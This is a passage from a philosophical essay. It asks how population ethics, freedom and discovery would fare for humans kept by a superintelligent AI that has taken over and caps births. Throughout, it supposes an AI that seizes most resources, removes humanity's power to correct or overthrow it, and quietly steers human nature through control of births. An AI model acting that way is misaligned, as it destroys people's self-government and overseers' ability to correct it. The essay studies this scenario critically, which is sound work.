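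Conly's claim that extra births do harm is the weakest part of her case when applied to kept humans. She was writing about a planet whose limits nobody had chosen. But a keeper chooses its humans' ration, and it could double the smallest one considered so far by giving up another trillionth of the Sun's output. If extra births would harm only the keeper, by using energy it had seized from humanity, it is hard to see why they would cancel anyone's right to have children. If the ration is fixed and more births would leave other people hungry, those people have a complaint. Conly's argument could then justify a limit that humans set for one another, though much of the blame for needing it would still belong to the keeper.

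### Living at the keeper's pleasure

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argued that people would be unfree even if their keeper let them have as many children as they wanted. He drew on Philip Pettit's republican theory, in which freedom requires more than an absence of interference. On Pettit's definition, one agent dominates another if it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful agent to take account of the interests and opinions of those it affects. A slave whose kind master lets him do much as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind.

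Sparrow applied this to an AI that has humanity's interests at heart. "The pets of kind owners are still pets", he wrote. Citizens can be free under a government if they can challenge its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow did not think it would be enough to guarantee that the AI would never want to harm people, because it would still have the power to do so. It would have to be unable to act against human interests, and he doubted that anyone could build such a limit into it. Fixing the AI's motives would also leave people with no remedy if it was wrong about their interests.

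On Sparrow's view, kept humans lose their reproductive freedom on the day of the takeover, whether or not the keeper ever refuses a birth. That seems right about their status, but the keeper's policy would still matter a great deal to them. A woman who wants three children is equally dominated whether her keeper allows them or stops her at one, but only the first policy lets her have the family she wants. Sparrow's argument is a reason not to build such an AI, though it is less useful for comparing the policies of one that already has power.

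Sparrow expected people living under a superior power to study its wishes and try to please it, as dogs and cats do with us. If the keeper decided case by case who could have children, anyone who hoped for a child would have a reason to flatter it and avoid complaining. A published rule, such as one birth for each death with places awarded by lottery, would remove much of that pressure. The keeper could also leave the allocation to an elected human council. People could then argue with the council and replace its members, although they would still have no say over the overall limit.

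### A limit that nobody can repeal

Conly meant her limit to be temporary. She expected it to give way to an average of two children per couple once the population had fallen to a sustainable size. Her argument depends on harm, so it justifies a limit only while the harm lasts. A keeper's permanent cap would need a justification that held in every future century, whatever happened to technology or the energy supply.

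To someone with an ordinary lifespan, a permanent limit may feel no different from a long one. A Chinese woman who was 20 when the one-child policy began was 55 when the government announced its end, too late for her to have more children. But she could hope that her child would have more choice. Under a permanent limit, parents would know that their descendants would face the same rule, and nobody born after the first generation would have had a chance to consent to it or vote against it.

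If ageing ended, the cap's permanence would matter to individuals too. If the cap was full and nobody died, a person who wanted a child would be refused forever. But if accidental deaths still freed places, a refusal would only be a delay. With average lives of 1,000 years, each woman could still have about two children, and someone who lost one lottery could enter hundreds more. A permanent cap with some deaths could therefore be easier to bear for a person who lives for centuries than a temporary quota is for someone with 20 fertile years.

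Permanence would also make mistakes harder to correct. China's leaders based their limit partly on projections that held fertility constant for a century, but later governments could change it. A keeper would probably forecast better, but it might be wrong about how much people minded the limit, especially if they had learned not to complain. Their contentment would be weak evidence that the limit did them no harm. The philosopher Jon Elster described in *Sour Grapes* (1983) how people stop wanting what they cannot have. People who had known only small families might sincerely say they wanted nothing else.

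China could find out whether its people still wanted larger families by lifting its birth limit and counting the births. Kept humans could not run that test because nobody could lift their limit.

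## Humanity's future under a permanent limit

A population that never grows can still include a vast number of people if it lasts long enough. Ten million people who each live 80 years have 125,000 births a year. If they and their descendants continued for a billion years, the number of lives would be:

10^7 × 10^9 / 80 = 1.25 × 10^14

That is about a thousand times the 120 billion people born so far. Even a population of 10,000 would have about as many births over a billion years as there have been in all of human history.

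A free humanity could be larger still. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) collected the best-known estimates of its possible size in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. They include one by Bostrom, who meant it to be conservative, and others by MacAskill and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves.

| Future | Lives per century | Duration in years | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
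| 10,000 kept humans | 12,500 | 1 billion | 1.25 × 10^11 |
| 10 million kept humans | 12.5 million | 1 billion | 1.25 × 10^14 |
| Earth only (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10 billion | 1 million | 10^14 |
| Earth only (Bostrom) | 1 billion | 1 billion | 10^16 |
| Solar System (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^19 | 10 billion | 10^27 |
| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^25 | 10 trillion | 10^36 |

A population capped at ten million for a billion years would include as many lives as a population of ten billion for a million years, assuming equal lifespans. But a civilisation that filled the Milky Way would include about 8 × 10^21 times as many lives as the capped population.

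### Whether the larger future would happen

A cap prevents only the lives that would otherwise have been lived, and Thorstad objects that writers on the long-term future often assume these lives without showing that they are likely. The large estimates are of how many people a region could hold, whereas demographers forecast how many there will be, and most expect numbers to fall. He cites Geruso and Spears's projection of fewer than 30 billion future births. A capped population of ten million would pass 30 billion births after 240,000 years. If the projection is right, a keeper that maintained a small population for that long could increase the total number of people who ever live.

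Thorstad doubts that groups with large families will reverse the decline, because birth rates are falling even in those groups and their customs could change long before they made up much of the population. These reasons are much weaker over 240,000 years, because sustained growth in a single group at any point in that period would make the projection wrong.

He also argues that settlers would spread slowly. If they took 1,000 years to fill each planet before moving on to a star five light years away, they would advance at one two-hundredth of the speed of light, 20 times slower than in a model he criticises. They would still cross the Milky Way in about 20 million years, a tiny part of the ten trillion years in the largest estimate. Slow settlement therefore matters mainly if something is likely to end humanity before it has spread.

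That risk reduces every figure in the table. If humanity has a 1% chance of dying out each century, it can expect to last about 99 more centuries. Ten million kept humans would then have about 1.2 billion descendants on average, a hundred-thousandth of the number in the table. For them to have a 50% chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to be below one in 14 million per century.

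A keeper might help humanity survive by deflecting asteroids, curing epidemics and preventing wars. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that competent AIs could stop their own values from drifting, so that even a slight concern for humans would last indefinitely. But anything that threatened the keeper would also threaten the humans it kept, and it might still decide to stop protecting them.

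Thorstad's objection is a reason to think the largest futures are less likely, but they remain relevant. Someone who gave the Solar System estimate a one-in-a-billion chance of coming true would still expect 10^18 lives from it, 8,000 times as many as in a kept population of ten million over a billion years. Theories of population ethics differ on whether such a small chance should count for so much.

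### How population ethics judges a smaller future

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Greaves surveys the main theories in *Population axiology*, and several of them can be written as short formulas. Let n be the number of people who ever live and w their average lifetime welfare, where zero is the welfare of a life barely worth living.

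Suppose ten million kept humans have very good lives, with an average welfare of 80, while a free civilisation that fills the Solar System averages 60. These numbers are invented, and the kept humans could just as easily be the less happy group.

| Theory | Value of an outcome | Better future in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | n × w | Free expansion, by trillions to one |
| Average view | w | The cap |
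| Variable value | g(n) × w, where g levels off as n grows | The cap, if g has nearly levelled off by 10^14 lives |
| Critical level | n × (w − α), where α is a minimum standard | Free expansion if α is below 60, the cap if α is between 60 and 80 |
| Neutrality about extra people | No fixed formula | Neither, on account of the extra lives alone |

On the total view, a permanent cap is an enormous loss even if everyone under it is happy. The view also implies that it can be better to divide a fixed ration among more people, even if each is worse off. The smallest ration in the earlier examples, a trillionth of the Sun's output, could support 38 billion people at 10 kilowatts each, or 1.9 trillion at 200 watts. If each person's welfare was 50 in the smaller population and 2 in the larger one, the larger population would still have twice the total welfare. Philosophers call this kind of result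 the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population with excellent lives, the total view ranks some much larger population as better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

The average view gives no reason to object to a cap, but it would justify some terrible ones. It implies that a single very happy person is better than billions who are slightly less happy. A keeper that followed this view could also defend creating a few people whose lives are worse than nothing instead of many whose lives are fairly good, because the larger group may lower the average more.

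Many people share the intuition that the philosopher Jan Narveson expressed in 1973, that we should make people happy but need not make happy people. On this view, the trillions who would never exist under a cap lose nothing, and only people who exist can have a complaint. Greaves shows how hard it is to turn this into a consistent theory. Suppose creating a child is neither better nor worse than not creating one. If "neither better nor worse" means equally good, then creating a child with a welfare of 5 is as good as creating no child, and so is creating the same child with a welfare of 100. The two would then be as good as each other, which is absurd.

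One option is to count only people who exist now. On that view, a keeper that treated today's people well and planned to torture everyone born later would be doing nothing wrong. Another option is to say that outcomes with different people in them cannot be compared. But then we could not call a blissful future better than a miserable one if different people lived in each.

Several philosophers have proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy all the conditions most of us would want. Greaves concludes that choosing a theory seems to mean choosing which intuition you are least unwilling to give up. Nobody can therefore show from the numbers alone whether a comfortable, permanently capped humanity is a disaster. The theories differ less on how a keeper should treat the people it keeps. If their number and identities are fixed, making all of them happier is an improvement on any plausible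 view.

#### Valuing how long humanity lasts

In *The Sum of Averages* (2023), Kalle Grill, a philosopher at Umeå University in Sweden, proposes a theory that suits a capped population unusually well. It averages the lifetime welfare of the people born in each year and adds up these averages over all years. On this theory it matters how well people live and how long humanity lasts, but not how many people there are. Ten million people for a billion years are worth as much as ten trillion for the same period, if their lives are equally good.

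Grill acknowledges that the theory has an odd consequence in the extreme case. It implies that a line of happy people living one at a time, each cloning herself on her deathbed, would be as good as a whole civilisation. He replies that such a future seems poor because it lacks culture, diversity and complexity, which may have value of their own. He also suggests giving some extra weight to numbers, for example to the first million good lives that begin each year. If people live 80 years, a million births a year requires a population of 80 million, so a cap of ten million would fall short.

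Grill counts each life in the year it begins and smooths the averages over 31 years. This has a strange result if people never die and stop having children. Starting about 15 years after the last birth, further years would add no value, however happy everyone was, although the long lives would still count in full at their dates of birth. A keeper that followed this theory would want a steady supply of new people, even if that meant shorter lives for those who already existed.

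#### A limit on how good the future can be

If value has an upper limit, a small future might come close to it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, describes a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people at a time are free, safe and very happy, wars have ended, and nature has recovered. Few people would give up a guarantee of this future for a 0.1% chance of an even better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, which suggests that most of us do not think value grows in proportion to the number of people.

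A keeper could support this utopia with very few resources. At 10 kilowatts each, 100 billion people would use less than three trillionths of the Sun's output. Losing the stars would then do humanity little harm, and the damage from a cap would depend mostly on how far below 100 billion the keeper set it and how much freedom people lost.

The essay argues against putting an upper limit on value. If there is one, the worth of a good deed today depends on how many happy people lived in ancient societies or live on distant planets, since they may already have used up most of the available value. A limit also seems much less plausible for suffering, since a hell with ten times as many people seems about ten times as bad. If value is limited but suffering isn't, even a tiny chance of a vast, miserable future could outweigh everything gained by survival. Someone who held this view might prefer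 a small capped humanity to a free one, because a small population could never create suffering on that scale, although the AI keeping it still could.

### Existential catastrophe without extinction

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord later defined existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", as quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* Neither definition requires anyone to die. Ord's *The precipice* (2020) lists three outcomes that humanity could never escape: extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and a dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form.

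Humanity living under an AI's permanent population cap fits the definitions better than it fits Ord's list. Civilisation would survive, and life might be pleasant, but people could never expand, choose their own government or repeal the limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* counts a similar outcome as a catastrophe, one in which a misaligned AI makes a future of almost no value and conserves humans as we have conserved giant pandas. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares judge a happier version the same way, calling it a waste of a universe for humanity to be "confined to a terrarium" when it could have filled the stars.

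Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers several definitions of the term. One covers any event that destroys a large fraction of the value humanity's future would have had. Her examples include climate change so severe that the Earth can permanently support far fewer people, even though humanity lasts just as long as it would have. A permanent population cap has the same effect on numbers. Under this definition, we could not be certain that a takeover was a catastrophe until we knew it was permanent, since the AI might relent after a thousand years. Greaves calls the definition reasonable, but worries that it could count a trivial act, such as helping someone across a road, as a catastrophe if the act led to a permanent dictatorship a century later. To avoid this, she explores definitions based on how much an event lowers the value we should expect humanity's future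 to have.

On the total view, a cap of ten million is almost indistinguishable from extinction because it destroys so much of the possible future. If a free humanity would have had 10^36 lives, extinction would lose all of them and the cap would lose all but one in 8 × 10^21. This result is troubling because the cap would still allow a thousand times as many lives as there have been so far. A definition designed to identify the worst losses on a cosmic scale is a poor guide to how much good would remain for the survivors.

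The takeover would cause most of that loss. Once an AI has taken the stars and left humans a trillionth of one star, they cannot fill the galaxy whether or not it limits births. A cap adds to the loss only if it holds the population below what the ration could comfortably support. On the total view, the most valuable concession people could ask for would therefore be a larger ration, since a right to unlimited births would soon be worth little without one.

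Even the takeover might not be a catastrophe from every point of view. Greaves notes that if another intelligent and sentient species replaced humans and lived well, the result need not be terrible from an impartial standpoint. The same would hold if an AI without feelings went on to create large numbers of happy beings. On the total view, an AI that filled the galaxy with happy digital minds might destroy very little value, while one that used it for something nobody experiences would destroy nearly all of it. Humanity would lose its own part in the future in either case.

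A permanent limit on resources would restrict what kept humans could become as well as their numbers. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that a small share of matter limits how much thinking anyone can do with it, so people who might eventually have grown into minds as capable as the keeper's never could. After the stars burn out and resources run low everywhere, a small ration would also mean shorter lives or fewer people. The essay argues that humanity could avoid this by waiting, perhaps for 1,000 years, before building superintelligence. *The Precipice* estimates that we lose the chance to reach only about one in five billion of the reachable galaxies each year, so a delay of 1,000 years would lose about one five-millionth of them.

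#### Safety in exchange for a cap

A permanent cap could be a bad bargain even if the keeper protected humanity from extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates this kind of trade-off with a strong world government that would reduce this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make civilisation 5% less valuable forever. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, so people should refuse it.

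Whether people should accept a keeper's population cap in exchange for safety depends on the same comparison. If the total view is right, a cap could eliminate nearly all of the future's value, so people should accept it only if they would almost certainly die out otherwise. If Grill is right, a cap might not reduce that value at all, and people should accept it even for a small gain in safety, provided that they would live as well under the keeper as without one.

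### The case for a stationary population

Economists once assumed that growth would end, and most of them dreaded it. Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848, thought humanity could be in a good condition after economic progress ceased. He thought that people who were no longer preoccupied with getting ahead could go on improving their minds, morals and ways of living, perhaps faster than before.

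Mill also valued wild places and being alone in them. Tarnmoor's *Solitude Is Essential* (2014) reprints the passage in which Mill imagines a world with hardly any room for wild shrubs or flowers. If the Earth had to lose so much of its pleasantness only to support a larger population that was no better or happier, he hoped people would be "content to be stationary, long before necessity compels them to it".

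Ten million people with the whole Earth to themselves would have about 15 square kilometres of land each, compared with less than two hectares today. They could have the solitude Mill wanted for people if the keeper left them the Earth rather than a sealed habitat. But Mill hoped that people would choose to stop growing in number before anything forced them to. Under a keeper, they would have the stable population he recommended without having chosen it, and the limit would save energy for the keeper rather than preserve the countryside for people, as Mill wanted.

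The American economist Herman Daly turned Mill's idea into a programme. In *A Population Perspective on the Steady State Economy*, he describes an economy with a constant population and a constant stock of physical goods, in which births equal deaths and production only replaces what wears out. The aim, he wrote in *From a Failed-Growth Economy to a Steady-State Economy* (2010), is to sustain a sufficient number of people for a long time. Such an economy could still change, and *Envisioning a successful steady-state economy* compares it to the Earth, which has evolved for billions of years without growing.

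According to Victor's *Population, migration, immigration*, Daly thought it better for more people to live, provided that their lives were spread out over time. He did not think fewer people were better in themselves. If too many people consume a lot today, they leave less for people later. Daly's view reconciles a limit on births with the total view, because a small population at any one time might allow more lives in the end.

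Whether it would do so for kept humans depends on the form of their ration. Suppose the keeper gives them a fixed store of energy, E joules, and each life uses cL, where c is a person's power use and L the length of a life. The store can support this many lives:

E / (cL)

The formula does not include population size. A fixed store of resources that can support a trillion lives can do so within a few centuries or over millions of years, so spreading the lives out, as Daly prefers, does not reduce the total. It may also be better, since later generations would have more knowledge to enjoy. But if the ration is a steady flow, such as a share of sunlight, and people cannot store what they do not use, a cap at half the population the flow could support would halve the number of possible lives.

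Daly's argument is strong for a planet with limited fuel, minerals and soil, but weaker for people near a star that will shine for another five billion years. If a keeper captured all the Sun's light, it would use almost all of it for itself, so a smaller human population would leave more energy for the keeper but no more for later humans.

### Discovery with few people

People make discoveries, so a small population makes fewer of them. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what this implies with a simple model. Income per person rises with the stock of useful ideas, A, and ideas grow at the rate:

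αN^λ / A^β

N is the number of people and α is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as people use up the easy ones. Estimates for modern economies suggest that β is about 3 if λ is 1, or about 2 if λ is 3/4.

Jones finds that progress eventually stops if the population shrinks by a constant percentage each year. When income is growing by 1% a year and the population is falling by 1%, income levels off at 60 to 90% above its starting level. A keeper that halved the population every 30 years would shrink it by 2.3% a year. With β at 3, income would level off only about a third above today's.

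A small population that stays constant has better prospects than one that keeps shrinking. It always produces some new ideas, so living standards rise without limit, though ever more slowly. If g is the growth rate at the start, solving Jones's equation for a constant population gives:

A(t) = A(0) × (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

If λ is 1, β is 3 and growth starts at 1% a year, 8.2 billion people would double their income in about 230 years. A population of ten million would have 1/820 as many discoverers and take about 190,000 years, or about 23,000 if λ is 3/4 and β is 2. Even under the more pessimistic first assumptions, the ten million would be 33 times as rich as we are after a billion years. When λ is 1, the stock of ideas depends only on the total number of years people have lived, so a small population that lasts long enough discovers as much as a large one.

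A very small society may also lose knowledge. Jones cites the economist Michael Kremer, who noted that technology in Tasmania declined over thousands of years after the island was cut off from Australia, and that the few people on nearby Flinders Island died out. Kremer thought such episodes mattered little for the world as a whole, but a keeper's habitat of a few thousand people would resemble Tasmania more than the world. Unlike the Tasmanians, its inhabitants could store their knowledge in writing, though practical skills can fade when nobody needs them.

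All this assumes that only humans make discoveries. Jones's equation leaves out AI, but if the keeper runs M minds that do research as well as people, the number of discoverers rises from N to N + M. With a billion such minds, ten million humans would make up about 1% of the total. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that a superintelligence will reach technological maturity, when it has essentially every technology that physics allows, long before it finishes spreading through the universe. After that, the size of the human population would have no effect on discoveries in medicine or energy.

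People's living standards would depend instead on their ration and on how much the keeper chose to tell them. A keeper that feared a rival AI might withhold most of computer science and perhaps much of physics. Humans would then have to make those discoveries themselves at the slow pace of Jones's model, if the keeper let them try. Under a generous keeper, scientists would face a different problem, because they would know it already had the answer to any question they worked on. Humans' own point of view would still matter in subjects such as art and their own history, and population size would continue to matter for those.

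### Variety and selection

A cap well above the minimum viable population would protect people from inbreeding, but many rare genetic variants would still disappear. A variant found in one person in a million has about 8,200 carriers today. A random sample of ten million people would include about ten carriers, and a sample of 10,000 would probably include none. The keeper could restore lost variants from stored genomes if it thought they were worth restoring.

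Cultures are harder to store. People now speak about 7,000 languages. If ten million people divided equally among them, each would have about 1,400 speakers, too few to support much literature or a choice of schools. A population of 10,000 could keep only a handful of languages in everyday use. Its ways of life could still vary greatly over time, but each person would have far fewer to choose from.

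Hanson is less worried about numbers than about the loss of competition. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that healthy cultures depend on natural selection. When there are many separate cultures and the unsuccessful ones shrink, harmful customs die out with the people who hold them. He thinks the modern world has too few distinct cultures and too little selection pressure on them, so it is drifting toward customs that cannot sustain it. Falling birth rates are his main example. He expects small groups that have many children, such as the Amish, to take over within a few centuries, unless digital minds arrive first and multiply freely in a competitive economy.

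He therefore objects to people who want strong limits on the reproduction of everything to prevent a Malthusian future. In his view, they are committed to cultural drift however much harm it does, and they trust governments to manage it.

A strict cap would weaken selection in the way Hanson fears. If a lottery assigns each birth, a community with good customs has no more children than one with bad customs. If the keeper also feeds and protects everyone, even a community that could not look after itself would survive. Over many generations, people might lose the habits and abilities that let humans live without a keeper, as domestic animals have lost some of what their wild ancestors needed. They would then be in much greater danger if the keeper failed.

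Selection favours whatever spreads, which may not be what anyone values. A reader who replied to Hanson imagined showing the modern world to a Stone Age visitor. The visitor would find much of it incomprehensible, but would recognise families, love and beauty, and could care about such a future. A future of spotless, empty houses tended by contented housekeeping machines would offer nothing to care about, even if the machines had outcompeted everything else. Malthusian selection also works through poverty and early death, which is a lot of suffering to accept for the sake of healthy cultures. People could test customs more gently by leaving communities that served them badly and joining others, and a cap on the whole population need not prevent that.

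Hanson's argument is more convincing as a warning that something will always shape later generations. Without competition, that could be chance, human choice or the keeper. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that lets humanity change but "put[s] its thumb on the scales", so that people slowly become what the AI prefers. A keeper that controlled births could do this easily. If it slightly favoured calm or obedient parents, it would need only a few dozen generations to change human nature noticeably, and no individual couple would see a pattern.

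Over a billion years, humans would certainly change in some way unless the keeper prevented it. That is more than 30 million human generations, and mammal species typically last about a million years. Greaves argues that it would be no catastrophe in itself if our descendants evolved into a different species. An AI that wanted *Homo sapiens* in particular might disagree, and hold people to their present form by choosing which embryos could develop. Humanity would then last about a thousand times longer than a typical mammal species.

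### What people need from later generations

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler makes an argument about the future that does not depend on adding up welfare. He borrows a situation from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and no child has been born for more than 25 years. Everyone alive can still expect a life of normal length, and the only difference is that there will be no people after them.

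Scheffler conjectured that many of us would react with grief, apathy and despair if there were to be no future generations. Some projects would obviously lose their point, such as the search for a cure that will take more than a lifetime to find. He thought scholarship, art, the upkeep of traditions, and perhaps even everyday pleasures would suffer too, because we understand them as parts of a human history that continues. We mostly carry on with confidence even though we know that we and everyone we love will die. Scheffler concluded that if we could not carry on without future generations, then in this respect the survival of strangers matters more to us than our own.

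Scheffler's conjecture about how people would feel is untested. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who replied in the same book, thought that friendship, music and much else would keep their value in a world without children. Susan Wolf, in another reply, asked why humanity's end should make our lives pointless if it comes soon, when its inevitable end in the distant future does not. Scheffler's view is plausible for people whose work is meant to outlast them, but less so for someone whose main pleasures are food and good company.

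A capped humanity that goes on having children avoids the situation Scheffler describes. There would always be a next generation to teach, and his argument doesn't require it to be larger than the last. He would have much less reason to regret that other galaxies go unsettled than someone who holds the total view. On his account, even a few thousand successors might be enough to make people confident that human life would continue.

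Ten million people, about one in 820 of those alive today, might not be enough to continue what a particular person cares about. Many languages, religious communities and local customs would disappear as the population fell to that number. The last people to share them would be in much the same position as the people in James's novel, even though humanity survived elsewhere. A keeper could ease this by letting every community shrink in proportion, but a community that began with fewer than a few hundred thousand members would still become tiny.

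Kept humans would also have less to give their successors. In Scheffler's infertile world, a cancer researcher loses her purpose because nobody will benefit from a cure. Under a generous keeper, people would be there to benefit, but the keeper would already have cured cancer. She could still write a song that her grandchildren sang, or raise kind children. Work to improve the future of humanity as a whole would lose its purpose, because the keeper would decide that future.

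A population that had stopped ageing and had no room for births under its cap would come closest to the loss Scheffler feared. Its members would have each other for as long as they lived, which may be a comfort James's characters lacked. But Scheffler argued in the same book that people also need to die, because our values depend on life having stages and limited time. If he is right on both points, people living endlessly among the same ten million would lack the new generations that give our projects a future and the deadlines that lead us to begin them.
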